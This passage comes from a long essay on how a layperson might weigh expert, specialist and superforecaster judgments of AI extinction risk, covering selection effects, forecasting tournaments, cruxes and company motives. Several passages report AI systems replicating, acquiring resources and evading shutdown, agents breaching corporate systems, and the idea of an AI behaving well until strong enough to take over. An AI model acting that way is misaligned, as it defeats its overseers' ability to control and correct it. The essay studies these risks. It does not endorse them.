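The strongest support for asking specialists is that people who know the research tend to be more concerned about AI risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of those who didn't. Field infers that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. In Grace's survey, respondents who had thought about the subject also tended to give a higher risk.

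The link in Field's data is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The comparison about turning off AI depends on very few people. About 20 to 25 respondents knew scalable oversight, so the 15% who agreed were three or four people. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average on that statement was 1.29. If all seven knew the term, a little over a fifth of the other respondents who knew it agreed. That is still below 41%, but that group has fewer than twenty people.

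Even a strong correlation would not show that learning about AI risk makes people more concerned. People who were already worried may have read more about the subject, which could also explain the link in Grace's survey. Low familiarity and low concern may also have a common cause. A researcher who distrusts arguments about machines nobody has built may see little point in reading the literature and also doubt the danger. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field cites, describes a similar difference between an engineering approach, which extrapolates from the problems of existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about far more advanced ones.

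Field's survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned of dangers from technology, including one in which Stuart Russell summarised the case for worrying about alignment. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. The respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the news article. If ignorance were the main reason for low concern, a clear summary by a respected expert might have raised it more. But the reading took less than five minutes, and with only 87 people continuing past it, about 22 per passage, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

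### The selection objection

Critics argue that specialists in AI risk are so concerned because the field attracts people who already were. People who think AI could well kill everyone have much more reason to spend a career on preventing that than people who think it will probably be harmless. The field would then be full of concerned people even if its research had never changed anyone's mind.

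The philosophy of religion has the same problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 67% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, but 69.5% of the specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. These figures come from *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay by a philosopher who came to believe in God through studying the arguments. For the 2009 survey, De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, puts the share of theists at 72.3% among philosophers of religion and 11.6% among other philosophers. The specialists know the arguments about God better than their colleagues do, but an atheist will point out that believers are more likely to choose the subject. Someone unconcerned about AI risk can likewise say that people who are already worried about it are more likely to specialise in it.

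The essay replies that selection affects the other philosophers too. If students see philosophy as hostile to religion, believers may avoid it, and then the atheist majority in the profession as a whole would prove little either. AI risk specialists can make a similar reply, because people who think AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to become AI researchers. This weakens the evidence from AI researchers and so puts the two groups on a more equal footing, but it gives no new reason to trust the specialists.

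De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and whether their beliefs had changed. Of the 139, 61% were theists and 43.9% mentioned their religious upbringing or identity as a reason for specialising. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to non-belief or agnosticism, often as undergraduates, and thirteen had gone the other way, so these changes slightly reduced the number of believers in the sample. De Cruz warns that people's own accounts of what influenced them are unreliable, and she recruited through a mailing list and blogs, so her sample may not be representative. Even so, her results suggest that the field has a theist majority much more because of who entered it than because of what they learned there.

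Selection can produce a large gap even from modest differences of opinion. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other 200 put it at 20%. The average is 4.8%. Now suppose that 2% of the first group and 30% of the second become AI risk specialists. The new field has 16 unconcerned members and 60 concerned ones, and its average estimate is

(16 × 1% + 60 × 20%) / 76 = 16%.

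The specialists' estimate is more than three times that of the population they came from, though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The same process would create a link between familiarity and concern like the one Field found. If the specialists then learn their subject's vocabulary, a survey will show an estimate of 16% among people who know the terms and about 4% among people who don't.

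Selection can continue after people enter the field. Suppose a quarter of the 60 concerned recruits study the arguments and conclude that the risk is only 1%. If those 15 people stay, the field's average estimate falls to about 12%. But they now have little reason to stay, and if they leave, the average among those who remain is 15%. A survey of working specialists would then barely reflect the fact that a quarter of the concerned recruits had changed their minds.

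The specialists could still be right. In the example, the true risk could be 20%, in which case the people who entered the field were right from the start. The objection is that their agreement adds no evidence beyond whatever convinced them before they began. A layperson who hears that most specialists are worried may therefore learn only about who becomes a specialist, not about AI.

### Replies to the objection

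Defenders of the specialists can answer that people in most fields are self-selected. Seismologists presumably think earthquakes are worth studying, and nobody distrusts them for it. This is a good reply to anyone who would dismiss specialists simply for choosing their subject, but the comparison with seismology is limited. People usually enter AI risk research because of a belief about the probability in dispute, whereas someone can find earthquakes important without holding any particular view about when the next one will strike. Seismologists also observe earthquakes every day, so they can discover that a theory is wrong even if they hoped it was right. AI risk specialists can test only parts of their case in this way, on existing systems.

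Specialists' arguments are also public, so other people can check them. A specialist may have entered the field on a hunch, but the case for instrumental convergence does not depend on his motives. The argument is that a system that is switched off will usually fail to achieve its goal, so a system with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off. An AI researcher new to the idea could look for a flaw within minutes, for example by asking whether today's systems pursue goals in the required sense.

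There is some evidence on how outsiders judge the arguments when they do consider them. In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, presented the alignment problem and an argument much like the one above, and asked whether they thought the arguments were valid. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that researchers who accepted the arguments had, on average, stronger citation records than those who thought them invalid, and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates examined many such relationships without correcting for their number, so some may be due to chance. The results still count against the idea that only weak researchers find the arguments convincing.

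Making the arguments public helps readers who can assess them more than readers who can't. A layperson still has to ask who has checked them, and there is a selection effect here too, because someone who thinks an argument is silly will seldom spend a year writing a careful rebuttal. Most of the people who have examined the case in detail may therefore be sympathetic to it even if it is poor. Counting only those who take the risk seriously as judges of it would make that sympathy a requirement.

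### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known evidence that selection does not fully explain why specialists worry about AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Neither entered AI because he feared it. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio has described a similar change of mind after the release of ChatGPT. Both had built their careers on the technology, so they had reason to resist concluding that it was dangerous.

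Their example shows that eminent researchers can become concerned without having chosen the field for that reason. It is weaker evidence that the specialists' arguments persuade people, because both men were responding largely to the speed of progress in AI, which anyone could see. LeCun saw the same progress and, according to Field, puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero, so a layperson who counts the two men's change of mind as evidence should count his view too.

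Famous converts are also a poor guide to which way opinion is moving. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* names Antony Flew and Edward Feser as prominent philosophers who came to believe in God through studying the arguments, but in De Cruz's sample slightly more people had lost their religion than had gained one. AI researchers who stopped worrying may be less newsworthy than those who became alarmed, so the known cases can't show which group is larger.

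Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are still suggestive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 20% for Bengio, which is at the top of Hinton's range of 10–20%. For people who have worked mainly on AI risk, it lists 46% for Paul Christiano, more than 80% for Dan Hendrycks and more than 95% for Yudkowsky. Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are well above the 5% median in Grace's 2023 survey and well below those of these specialists. This is the pattern we would expect if evidence can raise a researcher's estimate and selection explains much of the remaining gap. But two people are a tiny sample, and such figures are hard to compare.

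### Separating selection from persuasion

A single survey of specialists can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict that specialists will be concerned about AI risk. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what people believed before they began to study AI risk, and to follow up with those who later left the field.

With that information it would even be possible to correct for selection. In the example above, 2% of the unconcerned researchers entered the field, so each of the 16 who did stands for 50 people in the original population. Each of the 60 concerned entrants stands for three and a third. Suppose that years of study raise the estimates of the 16 from 1% to 10% and leave the 60 at 20%. The field's average rises only from 16% to about 18%, which looks like a minor change. Weighted to represent the original population, however, the average rises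 from 4.8% to 12%:

(800 × 10% + 200 × 20%) / 1,000 = 12%.

The few people who entered the field as sceptics are therefore its most informative members. The calculation depends on them resembling the sceptics who stayed away. They may not, because someone willing to take the job was perhaps already open to persuasion.

Assigning people to study AI risk would show whether study makes people more concerned or whether people who are already concerned choose to study it. An experimenter could recruit AI researchers for several months of paid work without telling them the subject, assign half of them at random to AI risk and the other half to something unrelated, and ask both groups to estimate the risk before and after. If study makes people more concerned, the first group's estimates should rise further than the second's. If specialists are concerned only because concerned people choose the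 field, the two groups' estimates should end up about the same. The material would have to include the best arguments on both sides, or the experiment would measure the effect of one-sided reading.

Existing studies only approximate assigned study. Gates approached the interviewees instead of waiting for volunteers, and *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said five or six months later that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. But the follow-up question did not cover the direction of the change, and the study had no comparison group. An adversarial collaboration, in which concerned and unconcerned forecasters work through each other's arguments, is closer to assigned study.

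*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares survey answers from before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case for expecting extinction, and a moderator then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, 60% of those who had known little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers can evidently be persuaded in an evening, but Soares co-wrote the paper, there was no control group, and listeners may have felt pressure to agree with him. A talk by a gifted sceptic might have moved the same people in the other direction.

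Before the talk, audience members who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as those who did not, which seems to conflict with Field's result. Selection can explain the difference, because the audience had chosen to attend and even the newcomers were probably more worried than most people who know little about AI risk. This could hide a link between familiarity and concern that exists in the wider population.

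Even a perfect experiment would show only whether study changes people's minds, not whether it brings them closer to the truth. De Cruz cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while most of those at Harvard rejected it. Both groups had studied the question with able teachers, and they could not both be right. An experimenter could guard against the influence of teachers by having people study AI risk in separate groups, with teachers who disagree with one another. If most of the groups still moved in the same direction, the arguments would be a more likely cause than the teachers.

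## The case for asking forecasters with a proven record

Studying AI risk can change people's views without making those views more accurate. But researchers can measure how accurately people forecast questions whose answers are now known, and scoring best on those questions is a reason to listen to them on AI risk too.

The claim rests on the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers two decades of forecasts by 284 specialists in politics and economics. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules, and they were hardly more accurate in their own fields than outside them. Those who explained everything by one big idea did worst. From 2011 to 2015 Tetlock helped lead thousands of volunteers in a forecasting contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Roughly the best 2% earned the name "superforecasters",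 and most of them stayed well ahead in later years, so their success was not just luck.

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters can expect the best average if they state the probabilities they believe.

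A forecasting score depends less on anyone's opinions than any other credential a layperson could use. Conference reviewers have to judge whether a paper is good, but two readers who calculate the same forecaster's score will get the same number, even if only one of them is worried about AI. The score therefore gives both of them a reason to listen to her that doesn't depend on who is right about AI risk. Superforecasters also avoid the selection objection to AI risk specialists, because they earned their title on questions about topics like elections, wars and prices, where neither fearing AI nor dismissing that fear helped them.

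### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare superforecasters with experts on the greatest dangers of the century. It lasted from June to October and involved 169 people, about half of them superforecasters. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants made forecasts and revised them in teams over four stages, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050 or 2100, so for these the organisers rewarded participants who correctly guessed what the others would say. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

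The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Only about 30 counted as experts on AI. One participant, Peter McCluskey, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organisers had picked people for having some respectable publication on one of the risks. The expert medians therefore can't represent either AI researchers or AI risk specialists as a whole.

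| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' median forecast is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and five to six times for catastrophe, so most of the disagreement is already present in the forecasts of catastrophe. Some teams argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places, but that argument addresses only whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

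The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to every other threat of extinction, including nuclear war and disease, although the gap was widest for AI. Part of the disagreement may therefore have nothing to do with AI. Experts may overrate the dangers they study, or superforecasters may underrate anything that has never happened.

The superforecasters did not dismiss the risk from AI. They thought AI was only half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but about five times as likely to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide extra money or researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

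Doubts about timing explain some of the superforecasters' low estimate. Among the 78 who answered a survey after the tournament, the median probability of extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%. It rose to 1% when the question assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, so it was still six times the superforecasters' median.

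### The adversarial collaboration

Neither group had persuaded the other by the end of the tournament. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that two months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this explanation with an adversarial collaboration of 22 people.

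The eleven unconcerned participants, whom the study calls sceptics, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected each to give a risk above 10%. The organisers began their search for concerned participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which is a grant-maker close to effective altruism and also paid for the study.

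Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction and a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants debated on a forum and spoke to someone from the other group every two weeks. The unconcerned group also read a series of essays on the case for concern, and most of them attended sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The unconcerned group spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31.

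After eight weeks the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the unconcerned group's had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. Even these small changes may have had little to do with the discussion. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded.

Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. The groups also agreed about a good deal. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand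 years, and the unconcerned group saw a 30% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the unconcerned group's median date was 2450.

They also reasoned from different starting points. The unconcerned participants tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned participants tended to list the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five items, and each item has a 50% chance of happening given that the earlier ones happen, the first method gives an extinction risk of about 3% and the second about 97%. Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is over which list describes the world. Vox calls this a disagreement about the burden of proof. In its reporter's experience, most laypeople find extinction the more extraordinary claim, but he can also see why someone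 would think it extraordinary for people to survive alongside a smarter species.

### The search for cruxes

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, in this case events that could happen by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate for 2100. The organisers chose 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts and studied a few in more depth. For each event, participants estimated the chance that it would happen and the risk if it did.

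The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would reach a certain conclusion by the end of 2030. It would have to find that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR reached that conclusion, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it didn't, Yael would come down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2. Blake thought the finding had a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the study combines into about 22%. The gap they should expect in 2030 is therefore

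22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2 = 21.6 points.

Resolving the best crux would remove about one point, or 5%, of their disagreement. Several popular topics did worse. Learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, or whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI models, would not have moved the median member of either group.

No crux could be expected to move the unconcerned group far, for a mathematical reason. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Someone who now says 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to holding an estimate of 1% or more in 2030, because a higher chance would push her average above 0.1%. The cruxes are weak partly because she is confident, and they would be just as weak whether or not her confidence was justified.

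The participants set out to find facts that would settle the argument about AI, but they also disagreed about whom to believe. Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the concerned group's median would drop to 6%, while the unconcerned group's would not change. One unconcerned participant explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views might be no reason to change his own.

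### Which cruxes events have settled

Most of the questions run until 2030, but AI has moved quickly since 2023. The table gives the groups' median forecasts for five of them, with the concerned group first. Before considering any crux, the concerned group estimated the risk at 25% and the other group at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk by 2100 if it does | State in December 2026 |
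|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | Open, with partial evidence |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 0.12% | Happened |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.2% | Open, though systems have shown the behaviour |
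| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33%, 19% | 26%, 0.2% | On course, with the test due in 2030 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 1% | Open until 2030 |

Only the mathematical question has a clear answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the problems on the list. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof a day later, and that Claude had made technical advances beyond Alpöge's command of the subject. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely by 2030, but neither had expected it to change their view of the risk much. The median concerned participant had said it would be slightly reassuring.

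The METR question is closer to a "yes" than it was in 2023. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven leading models and found that they could not yet carry out every part of autonomous replication. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model had a better than even chance of success in 15 of 20 types of task, but the models failed completely at the identity checks that financial firms require. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Progress Report* (2026), and concluded that agents in use there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This does not settle the question, because starting such a deployment is easier than keeping it going while people try to shut it down. Still, few people would now put the chance of a "yes"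 by 2030 as low as 1%.

A "yes" might not settle much of the disagreement. One unconcerned participant, under the alias James, noted that models could meet all three conditions "only barely", and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants also said they would be reassured, because somebody would have caught the danger in time. Others would be more worried. The concerned group's median would stay at 25% after a "yes" and fall to about 23% without one. The unconcerned group's median would rise tenfold after a "yes", to 1%, leaving a gap of 24 percentage points.

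The power-seeking question has two conditions, and events have met the first. An AI system must show power-seeking behaviour, which includes hacking on its own initiative, and its developer must then try to disable or destroy it. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models because of safety concerns, but pausing training does not meet the second condition.

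The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer survey of superforecasters, AI experts and the public, but that survey asks about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. The crux is about extinction, and only the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament can settle it, when the institute asks them again in 2030.

### Participants from the extremes

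The failure to converge doesn't prove that arguments about AI risk are useless, because the organisers sought people who put the risk below 1% or above 10%. The typical AI expert in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of extinction at 3%, would have qualified for neither group. People who have held a firm view for years have usually heard the main objections to it, so they may hear little that is new in another 31 or 80 hours. Someone with no settled opinion might move much further, as many newcomers did during the single evening at Harvard.

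The organisers had a good reason to choose people who disagreed strongly, since people who nearly agree can't reveal much about the causes of a large disagreement. The result is fairly good evidence that ignorance of the other side's case does not explain why these 22 people disagree. But because of the design, it can't show how an undecided person would respond to the same material, or which group is nearer the truth.

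The collaboration also gives reason to doubt that forecasters with good records agree about AI risk, since several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run questions too. Eleven forecasters from Samotsvety (2022), a group whose members also have strong records, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Six of them had been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, but the other five still gave 23%. On the same assumption, the tournament's superforecasters gave 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Existential catastrophe is a somewhat broader outcome than extinction, but that can hardly account for the whole difference. Individual answers within Samotsvety ranged from 4% to 98%, so a layperson who decides to trust forecasters with good records still has to choose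 among them.

### AI forecasters

Since 2026 a layperson can also ask an AI system for a forecast. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Specialised systems from start-ups perform best, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, so AI makes good forecasts available on far more questions.

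AI forecasters are weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters. Most estimates of AI risk depend on a series of such questions, for example whether people could stop a dangerous system if someone built one. The best forecasters, human and artificial, have also underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

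Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI forecasters to estimate how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds up to the death of a tenth of humanity. According to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, they put the chance of a catastrophe of that last size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, more than twice the 3.85% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. Forecasts for catastrophes caused by AI are harder to compare, because the AI forecasters' figure of less than 5% by 2050 could be as low as the superforecasters' 0.73% or almost as high as the experts' 5%.

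An AI forecaster has no career to protect or colleagues to please, but it may not be independent, because the company that trains it may profit if the public feels safe or is impressed by how powerful AI has become. A start-up that builds its forecaster on another company's model has the same problem. Good scores are only a partial safeguard, because a company could in principle shift a model's answers about AI without making its election forecasts less accurate. There is no sign in these results that any company has done so.

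The model's judgment is not clearly independent of human judgment either, because it was trained on human writing, including expert survey results, superforecasters' published explanations and decades of argument about superintelligence. Past results can correct mistakes in what people wrote about elections, but no past result can do this for human extinction, so the model's figure may be little more than an average of published opinions. A developer could test this by training two similar models, one without any text about AI risk, and comparing their estimates. Close agreement would suggest that the ordinary model was not merely repeating its training text. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because the other model would have lacked the good arguments as well as the bad ones.

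### From short questions to an unprecedented event

Both human and artificial forecasters earned their records on questions unlike the question of extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study of superforecasters in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite 2023 work by Tetlock and others, in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation on at least some types of question but were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead or less. Nobody has comparable results for forecasts covering the rest of the century. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point, drawing on a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser. Researchers do not know whether people with short-range skill can make good long-range forecasts.

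Time is one difficulty, and the superforecasters' method may be another. They often start from how frequently similar events have happened and adjust from there. This works well on most questions because most things change slowly, so a forecaster who always predicts continuity will have an excellent record until something changes abruptly. But as the concerned participants argued, it may be the wrong habit for a technology that could change everything at once.

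The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, is also poor at testing the very small probabilities on which the two sides differ. Imagine 100 questions about dramatic events, of which three happen. A forecaster who gives each event 3% gets an average score of 0.0291, and one who gives each 0.1% gets 0.0299. The second has understated the danger thirtyfold, but the difference in score is so small that a slightly better guess about one close election could cancel it out. A forecaster can therefore have a superb record and still make serious errors about rare disasters. Logarithmic scores penalize such errors more heavily, but testing forecasters with them still requires many rare events.

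Despite these objections, a forecasting record still has value. A forecaster who has learned to notice her own overconfidence, and to ask how often similar predictions came true, has habits that should help with almost any question. Both sides can also inspect her record, unlike a reputation for wisdom. But a good record justifies much more trust in a forecast about AI in 2028 than in one about humanity in 2100.

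If the forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook turn out to be right about how often AI causes a thousand deaths, that would be some reason to trust them about disasters that kill a million. We could learn a lot from the smaller disasters if the harm from AI grows gradually, but very little if a capable AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, since the years before a catastrophe might then look perfectly safe.

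## The case for discounting interested and like-minded judges

A good forecasting record is a reason to listen to someone, but hardly anyone has a record on questions like human extinction. Many critics instead name the people a layperson should ignore, relying on two arguments. The interest argument is that some judges gain from the verdict they give. The community argument is that many concerned judges belong to one social circle and took their opinion from it, so their alarm is not evidence about AI.

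Critics often conflate the argument against interested judges with the argument against like-minded ones, although the faults are different. A judge with an interest may not believe what he says, or may have come to believe it because it benefits him. A judge who has absorbed his friends' opinion believes it sincerely and may even lose money because of it. Proof that a judge is sincere therefore answers much of the first argument but doesn't address the second.

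### What companies and charities stand to gain

In October 2026 Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, listed the motives that critics most often attribute to AI companies. One is advertising, since an AI capable of killing everyone must also be able to do office work. Another is distraction, because coverage of extinction leaves less newspaper space for plagiarism or water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. If people think AI is too dangerous for ordinary companies, governments may restrict it to a few large ones.

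Cal Newport (2026), in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, reads *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a public letter by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a case of regulatory capture. He says Amodei lists the harms his own company's research might cause and then asks the government to slow down potential competitors while the leading companies carry on. Yann LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*.

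Safety organisations have the opposite problem, because they depend on grants from people who think the danger is real. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, a critical account published by From the New World, reports that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time it helped to draft a Californian AI bill. If the Center concluded that AI was harmless, its donors would have little reason to keep funding it. Some of the ties between donors and companies are also personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

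Many people who work on AI risk could earn more by building AI, so money doesn't explain their choice well. It better explains why an organisation that works on AI risk might be slow to say that the subject is unimportant.

### Testing the profit motive

Alexander thinks the commercial theories are plainly false, because researchers with nothing to sell are worried too. About half of the respondents in Grace's 2024 survey, most of them academics, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That isn't quite right, because Hinton worked for Google until 2023, but he resigned before he began to campaign.

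Three leaders of AI companies also voiced their fears before they founded those companies, so they cannot have invented the danger to sell their products. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked governments to regulate it.

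These early statements show where the belief came from, but not why someone voices it at a particular time. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in September 2026 he supported Amodei's call to slow down. He may have changed his mind twice as the evidence changed, or he may have held much the same view throughout and talked about it when that was useful.

Lobbying is a better guide to what companies want than interviews are. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It would have used legal liability to make AI developers guard against disasters that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, while Musk's company xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favour it after amendments, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*.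 This split is strong evidence against an industry-wide plot to capture regulation, which is what opponents had called the bill. But a company could fight liability and still welcome licences. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* allows that a licensing system might favour established firms.

Two more observations count against the marketing theory. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger worried about AI risk, reports that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, mostly through social pressure, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can talk. The pressure can't be very strong, since Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both spoke out under their own names while working at Anthropic. And LeCun, who distrusts the people giving the warnings, told Forlini that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly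 imagine". If he is right, executives who talk about extinction are damaging their own business.

This evidence is consistent with the claim that companies choose when to voice a sincere fear and pair it with policies that suit them, but it contradicts the stronger claim that executives made up the danger to get rich.

### Newport's argument about culture

Newport does not think money is the main explanation. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he writes that conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their behaviour. He set out the community argument in The New York Times in September 2026. He can accept everything Alexander says about sincerity, because he thinks the leaders of AI companies believe what they say and learned to believe it before there was any evidence.

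Ara's *Will AI lead us to extinction* (2026), a syndicated version of his article, traces the connections. Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly ran a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's writings. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Rationalists have long taken it for granted that AI will advance rapidly and transform the world. So when Altman calls his next models "sobering", Newport argues, he has not necessarily seen anything frightening. Such talk is "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I.", in a passage quoted by Zappable, in *Why are AI Researchers Concerned About AI Risk?*

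*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) also describes the same circle, following the friendships, marriages and grants that connect AI companies with safety institutes and charities. It describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 where nearly 500 people, including some employees of AI organisations, gathered to contemplate the possible end of humanity. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* reports that Coxon spent formative years among rationalists in London.

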